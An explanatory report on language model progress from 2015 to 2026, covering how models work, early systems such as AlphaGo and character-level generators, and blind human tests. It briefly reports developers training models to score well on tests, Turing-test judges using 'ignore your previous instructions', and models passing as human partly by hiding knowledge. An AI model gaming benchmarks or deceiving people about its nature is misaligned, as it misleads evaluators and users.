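# Progress in Language Models from 2015 to 2026

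## How language models work and how their progress is measured

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text and can write by making one such prediction after another. In 2015, language models produced text that became incoherent within a line or two. Some AI systems could master a single game, but none could hold a conversation or write a coherent paragraph. As of December 2026, language models write fluently, carry out software projects that would take skilled people days, and solve open problems in mathematics and physics. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing. It also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can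 check every step.

Models at both ends of that span start from the same exercise: given some text, predict what comes next.

### Predicting the next word

A language model computes the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next in a text. Given "She poured the coffee into a", it might assign 60% to "cup", 25% to "mug", 2% to "thermos", and the remaining 13% to tens of thousands of other words. The program then draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sentence, and repeats the calculation. If it draws "cup", a full stop or "and" is now likely. To produce an essay, the program repeats this step about a thousand times.

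The probabilities come from training on text that people have written. Suppose the coffee sentence appears in that text and continues with "thermos". The training procedure gives the model a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word. The penalty is about 3.9 for "thermos", at 2%, and would have been about 0.5 if the word had been "cup", at 60%. The procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and moves on to the next word. To keep penalties low, a model has to learn common phrases, but also facts to continue "The capital of Australia is" and some arithmetic to continue "17 × 23 =".

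The calculation always produces a next word, even when the model lacks the relevant fact, which is one reason fluent models still make things up. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of their makers, measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer to a factual question. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model.

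A language model predicts tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A common word such as "cup" is one token, while a rarer one may take two or three. Companies also charge by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 for every million tokens the model reads and $40 for every million it writes. A million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words.

### What is inside a model

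Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts in a model. OpenAI's GPT-1, released in 2018, had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion. Starting with GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI stopped publishing parameter counts for its leading models.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training text, with two used to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ operations.

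In 2015, language models usually arranged their parameters in a recurrent network. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and uses each token to update a running summary of the text so far. The summary has a fixed size, so information about early words fades as later ones are added. The best-known form, the LSTM (for "long short-term memory"), slows this fading with adjustable gates that control how much of the old summary is kept at each step. Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, are also slow. They must finish processing each word before starting the next, so they can't make full use of chips built to do thousands of calculations at once.

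The transformer, introduced in 2017, lets a model draw directly on any earlier part of the text. For each token, it computes a relevance score against every earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. After the words "The keys that Maria left on the kitchen table", the choice between "was" and "were" depends on "keys", eight words back. A recurrent network has to preserve the plural through seven updates of its summary, whereas a transformer can give "keys" a large weight. During training, a transformer can also process all the positions in a passage at once. Almost all later language models use this design, and the amount of text they can take in has grown greatly. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page lists a limit of one million tokens.

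### From predicting text to doing work

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, mostly web pages, books and computer code. A model that has only been pretrained is awkward to use. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because one question follows another in exam papers and lists of homework problems.

Post-training is further training that teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions, reason or use tools. For early chatbots, people wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then made the model more likely to give the kinds of answers people ranked higher.

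A reasoning model is trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The training relies heavily on tasks with a checkable result, such as a sum or a program that must pass certain tests, and rewards the model when the result is right. The steps are ordinary tokens, and generating them takes time and money. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, runs for nearly four minutes before the first token of its answer appears. The programmer Simon Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Willison (2026) reports in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that the drawing from GPT-6.2 Astra costs about 12 cents at the "high" setting and 89 cents at the maximum.

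An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. It still works by predicting tokens. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs the command and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Mollick (2026) describes using an agent to make charts. In early 2024, the job would have required guiding a chatbot through each step. In October 2026, an agent needed only a couple of sentences of instruction, and it did the research, graphing and layout in minutes, work that would have taken Mollick hours. It also caught an error in the number of months in the title.

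On larger jobs, one agent can direct others. Anthropic reports that in its own tests Claude Fable 5.2 ran loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinated hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. Agents can also fail in odd ways. Willison quotes a tester, Theo Browne, who told GPT-6.2 Astra to build a new level for a video game. Two hours in, the agent had stopped to ask which of two cryptically named files a reviewing program should write its clips to, and Browne had no way to answer.

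An agent's performance depends partly on the program surrounding the model. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a controlled study in which GLM-5.1's success rate on 100 programming tasks rose from 52.5% to 65.5% when researchers changed the model's tools, context and feedback but not its parameters. Scores on such tasks therefore measure a model in a particular setup, and a difference between scores from different years may partly reflect a change in setup.

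### The main generations

- 2015: recurrent models. Researchers used LSTMs to translate sentences, caption photographs and imitate the style of a text, generally with a separate model for each job.
- 2017: the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, presented it in *Attention Is All You Need* as a better way to translate.
- 2018: GPT-1. OpenAI pretrained a transformer on several thousand books, then trained it further for each task it was to perform.
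- 2019: GPT-2. This model had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from some eight million web pages. OpenAI held back the full version for nine months, citing the danger of misuse.
- 2020: GPT-3. A user could now put a few examples of a task into the prompt (the text a user supplies) and often get a passable result with no further training.
- 2022: ChatGPT. In November OpenAI put a post-trained descendant of GPT-3 on a free web page, and a mass public began talking to a language model.
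- 2023: GPT-4. Mollick calls it undeniably the best model in the world from early 2023 to early 2024. By October 2026 Mollick counted 180 models better than GPT-4 had been at its release, nineteen of which can run on a modern smartphone.
- 2024: the first reasoning models. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September, and other companies followed within months.
- 2025: working coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code came out in February. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, puts the real turn in November, when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 made such agents reliable enough for daily use.
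- December 2026: the strongest public models are Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI and the Gemini 4 models from Google. Anthropic also offers Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable with fewer safeguards, to approved organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research.

The first eight entries are fairly uncontroversial. The order at the top in 2026 depends on who is measuring and which work they choose to count. Artificial Analysis combines many tests into a single Intelligence Index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65. On 17 November it placed GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, at 59. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but rated it poor at software engineering. The paper's benchmark (a fixed set of tasks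 with a scoring rule) has 206 tasks from fields where the researchers expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, quantitative trading and law. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

The tests used to measure progress also change. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) removed a well-known science test from its index because the best models were scoring too close to full marks, and gave more weight to private questions that companies cannot train their models on. By November it was using another version of the index. A score of 65 in late 2026 therefore cannot be compared directly with a score from 2023, let alone one from 2015, when models could not have attempted most of the tasks.

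Models' abilities are also too uneven for a single number to describe. In Anthropic's published results, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on a test of operating a computer but 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects. Mollick finds AI still quite bad at long-form writing, although in mathematics it went from terrible to superhuman in 30 months. High test scores also do not yet mean that a model can do an employee's job well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its staff, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of capabilities. Hong, Burnham and Bye argue in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that this is partly because test designers favor tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models specifically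 to do well on the tests.

Tracking the change since 2015 takes several kinds of evidence, all of which have weaknesses. Records from 2015 show only what researchers chose to demonstrate. Anyone can judge a writing sample, but it may be a lucky one that someone picked. Controlled experiments isolate a single ability, though their results may depend on how the questions are worded. Standard tests give clear scores that can overstate practical skill. Timed tasks are closer to real work, but even the longest are now too easy to measure the best models. Mathematical proofs are certain but reveal little about work that can't be checked as exactly. Companies that report on their own use of AI often have something to sell, and independent trials are so slow that newer models overtake the ones being studied. The causes of progress are hard to separate because computing power, data and methods all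 improved together. Old forecasts show what people expected, though many are too vague to score.

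## What AI systems could and could not do in 2015

In 2015, AI systems came closest to human ability in playing games. Language programs could spell, translate passably and suggest replies to simple emails, but any open-ended text they wrote soon stopped making sense. Most of the evidence comes from papers and demonstrations by the people who built the systems, who also chose which examples to publish.

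### Atari and Go

In February 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, which described a program that taught itself to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The program received the picture on the screen, the score, the number of lives left and the number of available actions, but no information about what any action did. It started by acting at random, used the resulting changes in score to estimate how many points each action would eventually bring, and increasingly chose the action with the highest estimate. In Breakout, where the player bats a ball at a wall of bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall and destroy the bricks from there.

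For comparison, a professional games tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes. The program scored more than 75% on 29 of the 49 games, on a scale where random play is 0% and the tester's score is 100%. Mnih and colleagues call this level comparable to the tester's. The comparison somewhat favours the program, because it had trained for the equivalent of 38 days on each game, and two hours is too little practice to become an expert. The program did worst on Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before scoring anything. Random button presses almost never get that far, so the program had hardly any points to learn from.

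Go was a harder problem. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search every possible sequence. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) explains how DeepMind's AlphaGo narrowed the search. One neural network learned to predict strong players' moves from some 30 million positions in online games, and was right 57% of the time. A copy of this network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Another network learned to estimate who would win, using 30 million positions from games the improved copy had played. During a match, AlphaGo used the move predictions to decide which lines of play to explore, and judged the positions it reached by combining the estimates of the winner with the results of fast simulated games.

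Between 5 and 9 October 2015, the computer program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, by five games to none. No program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap before, and many people had thought this was at least a decade away. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. Science News' *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go* compared the result to the computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess, but Kasparov was the world champion, while Fan Hui held the second of nine professional grades. AlphaGo's four-to-one win in March 2016 over Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, was a closer parallel.

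AlphaGo could not play chess or explain its moves. Its networks took in a description of a 19×19 board and produced either probabilities for the legal moves or an estimate of the winner, and training had set every parameter for that purpose. The Atari program was just as narrow. DeepMind used the same design and learning procedure for every game, but trained a new network from scratch each time, on 38 days' worth of play. The network that had mastered Breakout was no use at Pong, because its parameters linked patterns of pixels in Breakout to the value of moves in Breakout.

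Text is a more flexible format than a game board. A question, a poem and a computer program are all strings of characters, so a system that could continue any string well would have many skills. No system came close to this in 2015, although one demonstration made people wonder whether it was possible.

### Karpathy's text generator

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) trained LSTMs on Shakespeare, Wikipedia, a mathematics textbook and Linux source code, then used them to generate similar text. The blog post went viral. Thomas (2025) recalls in *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'* that before the post, programmers outside AI laboratories still felt they were living through an "AI winter".

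Karpathy's networks predicted single characters, so they had to learn even what a word is. If the training text is "hello", the network should predict "e" after "h" and "l" after "e". After the first "l" it should predict another "l", but after the second it should predict "o", so it needs its running summary of the text to tell the two cases apart. Otherwise the networks learned and generated text like any other language model, drawing each new character at random from the predicted probabilities.

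The program needed some randomness in choosing each character to avoid repeating itself. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely character. With the temperature close to zero, a network trained on the essays of the startup investor Paul Graham wrote "they were all the same thing that was a startup" over and over.

Karpathy also printed samples from a network as it trained on *War and Peace*. After 100 rounds it produced jumbled letters with spaces between them. By round 500 it could spell short words such as "we" and "his", and by round 2,000 it could use quotation marks and the characters' names correctly, as in "Why do what that day," replied Natasha. Themes spanning several words emerged last.

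The finished networks reproduced the form of a text far better than its meaning. The Shakespeare network trained for a few hours on 4.4 megabytes of plays. It correctly set out speeches under the names of real characters, but it gave King Lear nonsensical lines such as "Your sight and several breath, will wear the gods / With his heads". Short speeches made more sense, such as Viola's only line in one scene, "I'll drink it."

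A network trained on Wikipedia began an article with the words "Naturalism and decision for the majority of Arab countries' capitalide". It also closed the brackets it opened, laid out headings and lists, and made up a plausible web address.

The Linux network, with about 10 million parameters, wrote code that looked right at a glance. It indented its lines correctly and closed the brackets it had opened. But it also used variables it had never defined, checked whether a variable was equal to itself, and returned values from functions it had declared to return nothing. The network trained on the mathematics textbook similarly opened a proof and closed it as a lemma. Karpathy attributes such mistakes to the network failing to retain how a passage began by the time it reached the end. The Linux network's longest faultless passages included the standard Linux licence notice, which appears at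 the top of many files and which the network had memorized.

Two days after Karpathy's post, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg tried to do the same without a neural network, using about 30 lines of code. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models*, he counted how often each character follows each string of a given length in Karpathy's Shakespeare file. After "ello", for example, the next character is "w" 82% of the time. To generate text, the program looks up the last few characters and picks the next one at random, in proportion to those counts.

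When the program based each character on the previous two, it wrote gibberish such as "Fif thad yourty". With four, it wrote mostly English words. With ten, it produced lines like "I could be forgiven you, you're welcome", and Goldberg judged the results to be on a par with Karpathy's.

That verdict slightly underrates the network. Few ten-character strings occur often in Shakespeare, so the table frequently lists only one possible next character, and the program copies a play until it reaches a phrase that also appears in another. In Goldberg's sample, Biron says "Hide thy head", the start of one of his lines in *Love's Labour's Lost*. Karpathy's network produced more new text, including words like "srain" that are not English. Still, a reader might not be able to tell from the samples which program had learned anything about language.

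Goldberg was more impressed by the Linux samples. Goldberg's program used only the previous 20 characters, so it had no information about a bracket opened 200 characters earlier, and it failed to keep brackets and indentation consistent. However, it used counts from only a 6-megabyte extract of Linux, while the network in the blog post had been trained on 474 megabytes.

*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) compared the two kinds of model more fairly by giving them the same text. On *War and Peace*, the average penalty per character was 1.077 for the best recurrent network and 1.195 for a more refined counting model that looked back 20 characters. These penalties correspond roughly to giving the correct character a 34% chance and a 30% chance. On the Linux extract, the penalties were 0.840 and 0.889, or about 43% and 41%. The network did only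 slightly better on both texts, which helps explain why the samples looked so similar.

Karpathy and colleagues traced the advantage to characters that depend on something much earlier in the text. They found one memory cell in the network that switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for as many as 230 characters, although training had covered only 100 characters at a time. Another cell counted down towards the end of each line. The network learned to do this from the text, without being programmed to track quotations or lines. Following an argument or a plot would have required keeping track of much more, and the samples show no sign that the network had learned to do so.

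Karpathy chose the excerpts in the post because they were fun to read. Unusually, readers could check whether they were typical, because Karpathy also published 100,000 characters of generated Shakespeare, a megabyte of generated Linux code and the program. A decade later, Thomas wrote a new version of the program, trained it on Shakespeare and got much the same mixture, including the line "We are hax on me but the way to stop."

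### A chatbot trained on film subtitles

Chatbots had existed since the 1960s, but most relied on hand-written rules. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) of Google replaced the rules with a recurrent network that learned from examples alone how to reply. They used a design from machine translation called sequence-to-sequence, in which the network summarizes what the other person has said and then generates a reply from that summary.

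Vinyals and Le trained one version of their conversational model on about 30 million tokens of conversations from a computer helpdesk, and another on film subtitles containing 62 million sentences and 923 million tokens. Subtitles do not show who is speaking, so they treated every sentence as a reply to the one before it, although often the same character was still talking.

A person playing the part of a customer tested the helpdesk version. In one session, the customer reported being unable to connect to the company network. The chatbot asked about the operating system, the error message and whether the customer was at home, then gave the address of a web page, and the customer said the connection now worked. The page contained relevant information, but because the customer was acting, the session doesn't show that the advice would have fixed a real problem. In another session, about a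 crashing browser, the customer began by saying that the computer ran Linux, but the chatbot still asked whether it was a Windows machine, and then whether it ran Windows XP or Windows 7.

The chatbot trained on film subtitles could respond to questions on many topics, but its answers were unreliable. It answered correctly that the sky is blue, that cats cannot fly and that two plus two is four. It also answered that spiders have three legs, that centipedes have eight, and that ten minus two is seventy-two. When asked about the purpose of life, it replied "to serve the greater good". When then asked to define morality, it changed the subject, said it had no ethics, and finally said it was not in the mood for a philosophical debate.

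Vinyals and Le acknowledged that their chatbot lacked a consistent personality. When someone asked what its job was, it said it was a lawyer, and when they asked what it did, it said it was a doctor. The network had learned which replies tend to follow which remarks, so it gave answers that were each plausible for a film character, but nothing in its training required them to come from the same person. Vinyals and Le also listed the lack of general world knowledge as a limitation, and noted that predicting the next sentence doesn't capture well what people want from a conversation, which is usually to exchange information over a longer stretch.

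The researchers also tested their chatbot more systematically. They put 200 questions to it and to CleverBot, a popular chatbot on the web, and asked four people which answers they preferred. At least three of the four chose the new chatbot on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60. The judges called 20 a tie and disagreed about the remaining 23. CleverBot was weak competition. When asked for the deepest spot in the world, it said "What?", while the new chatbot said "The pacific ocean". Because the judges rated each answer separately, the test could not have caught contradictions between answers, such as the chatbot saying it was a lawyer and then a doctor.

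*The Rapidly Changing Landscape of Conversational Agents* (Mathur and Singh, 2018) describes this as a problem for the whole field. A remark can have many good replies, so researchers could not score a chatbot against a list of correct answers, and they published snippets of conversation as evidence. They also commonly reported perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 17 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 17 equally likely words. The film chatbot had a perplexity of 17 on subtitles it had not seen, compared with 28 for a model based on counts of five-word sequences. The chatbot was clearly better at predicting text, but perplexity does not measure whether anyone would want to talk to it.

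### Translation, email and a reading test

Recurrent networks did better when the task limited what they could write. In translation, the source sentence supplies the meaning, and the network only has to express it in another language. Researchers usually scored translations with BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with one by a human. Good translations can differ in wording, so even a professional translator would score well below 100.

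On a standard English-to-French test from 2014, the best older system, which pieced translations together from a huge table of phrases, scored 37.0. A neural system by Luong and colleagues scored 37.5 in a paper presented in 2015. Its network had a fixed vocabulary, so it wrote a placeholder for any other word, and a separate step looked up the missing word in a dictionary. The lead was small, but the older approach had taken many years to refine, and neural translation was about two years old. Google Translate began to switch to neural networks in late 2016.

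Long sentences were especially hard to translate because the network had to fit the whole original into a fixed-size summary. By 2015 many translation systems eased the problem with attention, which let the network look back at individual words and later became the basis of the transformer. Karpathy called attention "the most interesting recent architectural innovation in neural networks".

In November 2015 Google used the chatbot's design in Smart Reply, a feature of its Inbox email app that suggested up to three short answers to a message. Greg Corrado, who announced it, described an early prototype that tended to answer almost any email with "I love you". The phrase is short, common and rarely out of place grammatically, so the network gave it a high probability whatever the message said. The engineers fixed this by adjusting for how common each reply is in general, which favored replies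 that suited the particular message.

Google's Smart Reply suggested three short replies to emails in the Inbox app. One network decided whether an email called for a short reply. A sequence-to-sequence network then ranked replies from a list that Google had vetted, and a final step made sure that the three suggestions did not all mean the same thing. By early 2016, people were using the suggestions for about a tenth of the replies they sent from Inbox on their phones. A similar system had given inconsistent answers about its profession in open conversation, but the technique was good enough to suggest replies such as "Sounds good, see you then" when the system chose from a list and a person made the final decision.

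Reading comprehension was harder to judge. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) called it "an elusive challenge" in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* and built a test large enough to train neural networks on. CNN and the Daily Mail print a few summary points with each article, and the researchers turned these into questions by removing a name. One story reported that a BBC producer would not press charges against the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson, and the system had to supply the producer's name. This method produced more than a million questions without anyone having to write them.

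Someone who follows the news could guess the answers to some of these questions, such as who hit a producer, without reading the story. Hermann and colleagues therefore replaced every name with a code such as "ent23" and shuffled the codes from story to story, so that a system could find the answer only in the article. Always choosing the most frequent name in the article gave the right answer to 33% of the CNN questions. Their best network answered 64% of the CNN questions correctly, and another of their networks answered 69% of the Daily Mail questions correctly.

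Scores on the CNN questions rose to around 75% within a year, leaving little room for improvement. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, examined 100 of the questions by hand and judged that 25 were ambiguous, very hard even for people, or spoiled by mistakes in the coding of names. Only two required combining several sentences. In most of the others, a single sentence in the article resembled the question closely enough to reveal the answer. *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (2016) cites this analysis and concludes that its combined models may be close to the highest possible score. The networks had become good at finding the right sentence and picking a name out of it, a useful but small part of reading.

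### Could AI understand sentences or write paragraphs?

None of the networks in these demonstrations wrote a coherent paragraph of its own. Karpathy's networks rarely stayed coherent through a long sentence, and the chatbot's better answers were only a few words long. People often say that AI in 2015 could not understand sentences or write coherent paragraphs, and they are nearly right about the paragraphs.

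Researchers had good reason to publish their best samples, so if even those were incoherent, the rest were probably no better. Published successes are less convincing for the same reason. A chatbot that correctly said cats cannot fly may also have given many nonsensical answers that the researchers left out.

Some software in 2015 could produce coherent paragraphs, but the coherence came from human writers. The Associated Press was already publishing about 3,000 automated stories on company earnings every quarter. Its software inserted figures into templates and chose between phrases according to rules, all of which people had written. Translation programs could also turn a coherent French paragraph into a fairly coherent English one, because the writer of the original had already organized the ideas.

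Networks could sometimes write a good sentence, too. In February 2016, Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google published samples from a much larger LSTM trained on nearly a billion words of news. One sample, about online challenges that "an increasing number of companies now must tackle", is grammatical and almost sensible throughout. The training data consisted of single sentences in random order, so the network could not learn how one sentence leads to the next.

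By 2015, AI systems could do some of what understanding a sentence requires. A translation system has to work out which noun a verb belongs to and which sense of a word the author meant, and the best ones often did. Neural networks tested on questions about CNN news articles found the right name about twice as often as a simple guess would have. But systems could usually do well on such tasks by exploiting regularities in the wording. When researchers removed most of these shortcuts, as in the pronoun puzzles known as Winograd schemas, programs did little better than chance. In a contest that ended in February 2016, the winning program answered just under 60% of eighth-grade science questions correctly.

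These results also show only what people had tried. Karpathy's largest networks were as big as one graphics card could hold, and they trained for a few days. Three years later, GPT-1 had more than ten times as many parameters. Nobody in 2015 knew how a network would write if it were thousands of times larger and trained on a large part of the web.

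## The same writing tasks given to successive models

Giving successive models the same prompt is a simple way to see how their writing has changed. OpenAI has published a web page comparing responses to 14 prompts from five of its models, dated from 2018 to 2025: GPT-1, GPT-2, text-davinci-001 (a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions), GPT-4 and GPT-5. The prompts include requests for a limerick about a dog and a 50-word story about a toaster that becomes sentient.

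| Model | From the limerick | From the toaster story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | "a dog ! she did n't want to be the one" | "it 's only the idea that makes it sentient" |
| GPT-2 (2019) | "Dog, reached for me / Next thought I tried to chew" | "Write a 100-word story based on 30 days" |
| text-davinci-001 (2021) | "There was a young dog named Rex" | "It started ignoring the bread, burning it" |
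| GPT-4 (2023) | "With a wag and a woof / It danced on the roof" | "the humble toaster unexpectedly awoke, newly sentient" |
| GPT-5 (2025) | "He'd chase his own tail, / And trip on a pail" | "I am more than crumbs!" |

GPT-1 wrote mostly grammatical sentences but followed neither request. Its limerick mentions a dog and then reads like a scene from a novel, the kind of text the model was trained on. Its toaster story repeats one thought about whether "it" can be killed and never mentions a toaster. GPT-2 at least broke its poem into lines, but they don't rhyme and make little sense. It responded to the story request with another writing assignment, as models that have only been pretrained often do.

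Text-davinci-001, the 2021 model, was the first to do what the prompt asked. In a limerick, the first, second and fifth lines rhyme, and so do the shorter third and fourth. The model's limerick rhymes "Rex" with "perplex" and nearly with "next", although it uses "perplex" as a noun and the rhythm is uneven. Its toaster story has a plot, in which the toaster grows to love a voice and then overhears that a newer model will replace it. But the story runs to 84 words and breaks off mid-sentence.

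GPT-4's story is exactly 50 words long, and GPT-5's has 49, or 50 if "mid-air" counts as two. GPT-4's limerick has a nearly regular rhythm, but its second line is padded with "far and wide too" to rhyme with "Peru". GPT-5's limerick keeps the rhythm throughout and includes more events, though its dog ends up napping "with a snore like a lark", which makes little sense because larks don't snore. By this point the remaining differences are mostly matters of taste.

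These samples exaggerate the change in some ways. OpenAI chose the prompts and says the page aims to highlight progress. The page shows one answer per model, and another try might have turned out better or worse. GPT-1 and GPT-2 were also not trained to follow instructions, so part of the jump between 2019 and 2021 reflects post-training. GPT-2 might have written a better dog poem if its prompt had included several limericks.

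Post-training also accounts for some differences between the later models. When OpenAI asked GPT-4 and GPT-5 what they would say to a future OpenAI model, GPT-4 first said that it couldn't express personal desires, then listed five topics. GPT-5 answered without a disclaimer, with questions such as "What did we get wrong?" GPT-4 could surely have written those questions, so OpenAI had probably changed how it trained its models to talk about themselves.

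*Growing Up Overnight*, a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, gave four models its own prompts. Most were the openings of sentences, which a pretrained model can continue without being trained to follow instructions. The oldest model, Jozefowicz and colleagues' large LSTM from 2016, continued "It was the best of times" with "it would be a tragedy if the airlines canceled". GPT-1 completed Dickens's phrase, then wrote about a road trip and a return to Los Angeles. GPT-2 wrote several connected sentences about going to college in San Francisco before ending with "difficult for me me me". GPT-3.5, from 2022, recited much of Dickens's opening paragraph and then started an essay about it.

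None of the first three models had been trained to follow instructions, so the progress from 2016 to 2019 is real. Size doesn't explain all of it, since the LSTM had about a billion parameters, more than eight times as many as GPT-1. However, the LSTM was trained only on shuffled sentences.

### Telling machine text from human text

GPT-5's limerick is clearly better than GPT-1's. Blind tests give a more precise comparison by measuring whether readers who don't know the source can tell a model's writing from a person's.

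In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI gave GPT-3 models of different sizes the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from a news website and had them write an article of about 200 words for each title. Each model also received three earlier news articles as examples. Software selected the outputs, so nobody could pick the best ones. For each model, about 80 Americans read a mixture of real and generated articles and judged whether a human or a machine had written each one.

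Participants were right 76% of the time about the smallest model's articles, 55% about those from a model with 13 billion parameters, and 52% about those from the full GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. To check that people were paying attention, the researchers also tested deliberately bad articles, made with a small model, no examples and extra randomness, and participants were right about those 86% of the time. With articles of about 500 words, accuracy was again 52% for GPT-3, and 88% for the bad ones.

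Only 12% of judgments were correct for the most convincing article, which was about a split in the United Methodist Church. It states that the church had split once before, in 1968, when about a tenth of its members left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. The Evangelical United Brethren actually merged with the Methodists that year. The article sounds like journalism, and a reader who doesn't know the church's history has no reason to doubt it. More people recognized the least convincing article, about an actor's tuxedo, as machine-written because it repeats "You can change your mind" three times in a row.

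Readers could barely distinguish GPT-3's news articles from human ones, so researchers could learn little about later models from the same task. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of news text from 1,054 people and found that they could not reliably recognize text written by any of six models. The progress since 2020 is that much smaller models can now pass this test, some with as few as 7 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth of GPT-3's size.

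Conversation is a harder test, because the judge can ask follow-up questions. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, have run a series of such tests. At first, each judge talked to only one partner, either a person or a machine. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games with the best of the prompts tried. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) put the figure at 54%. Judges recognized the real people as human more often, in 66% and 67% of games, but still mistook about a third of them for machines.

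In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) then used Turing's arrangement of one judge and two partners. They recruited 126 students and 158 people from a website for research participants. Each judge messaged a human and an AI system side by side for five minutes before saying which was the human.

| System | How often judges chose it over the real person |
|---|---|
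| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, told to play a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic prompt | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% |

ELIZA is a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. Its low score shows that the judges could often spot a weak imitation, though nearly a quarter of them picked it over a person. One of these judges did so because the person had seemed too hostile.

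Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human twice as often when Jones and Bergen told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. GPT-4o, given only the basic prompt, scored slightly lower than ELIZA, an otherwise far less capable program. A high score depends heavily on sounding casual, and sometimes on hiding knowledge. One judge correctly identified the human because "They didn't know something that any AI should know."

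The conversations were also short, with a median of eight messages, and 61% of games included small talk. Judges did best when they wrote something strange or told their partner to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. Models had clearly improved since Google's 2015 chatbot, trained on film subtitles, which contradicted itself about its job within a couple of questions. But a five-minute conversation can't show how long a later model would stay consistent.

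### Blind comparisons of fiction

Other studies have asked readers which of two texts they prefer, because a text can pass for human without being good. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with 28 writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing. Each writer and model wrote up to 450 words in the style of a famous author, such as Margaret Atwood or Salman Rushdie. All received the same instructions, 20 sample passages and a description of the scene's events. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing who had written them.

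The writers and general readers disagreed about the standard versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The reported odds imply that the writers thought the model's passage was better written about 27% of the time, and general readers about 57%. The researchers then trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. With these versions, the writers preferred the model's passage 58% of the time and general readers 70%.

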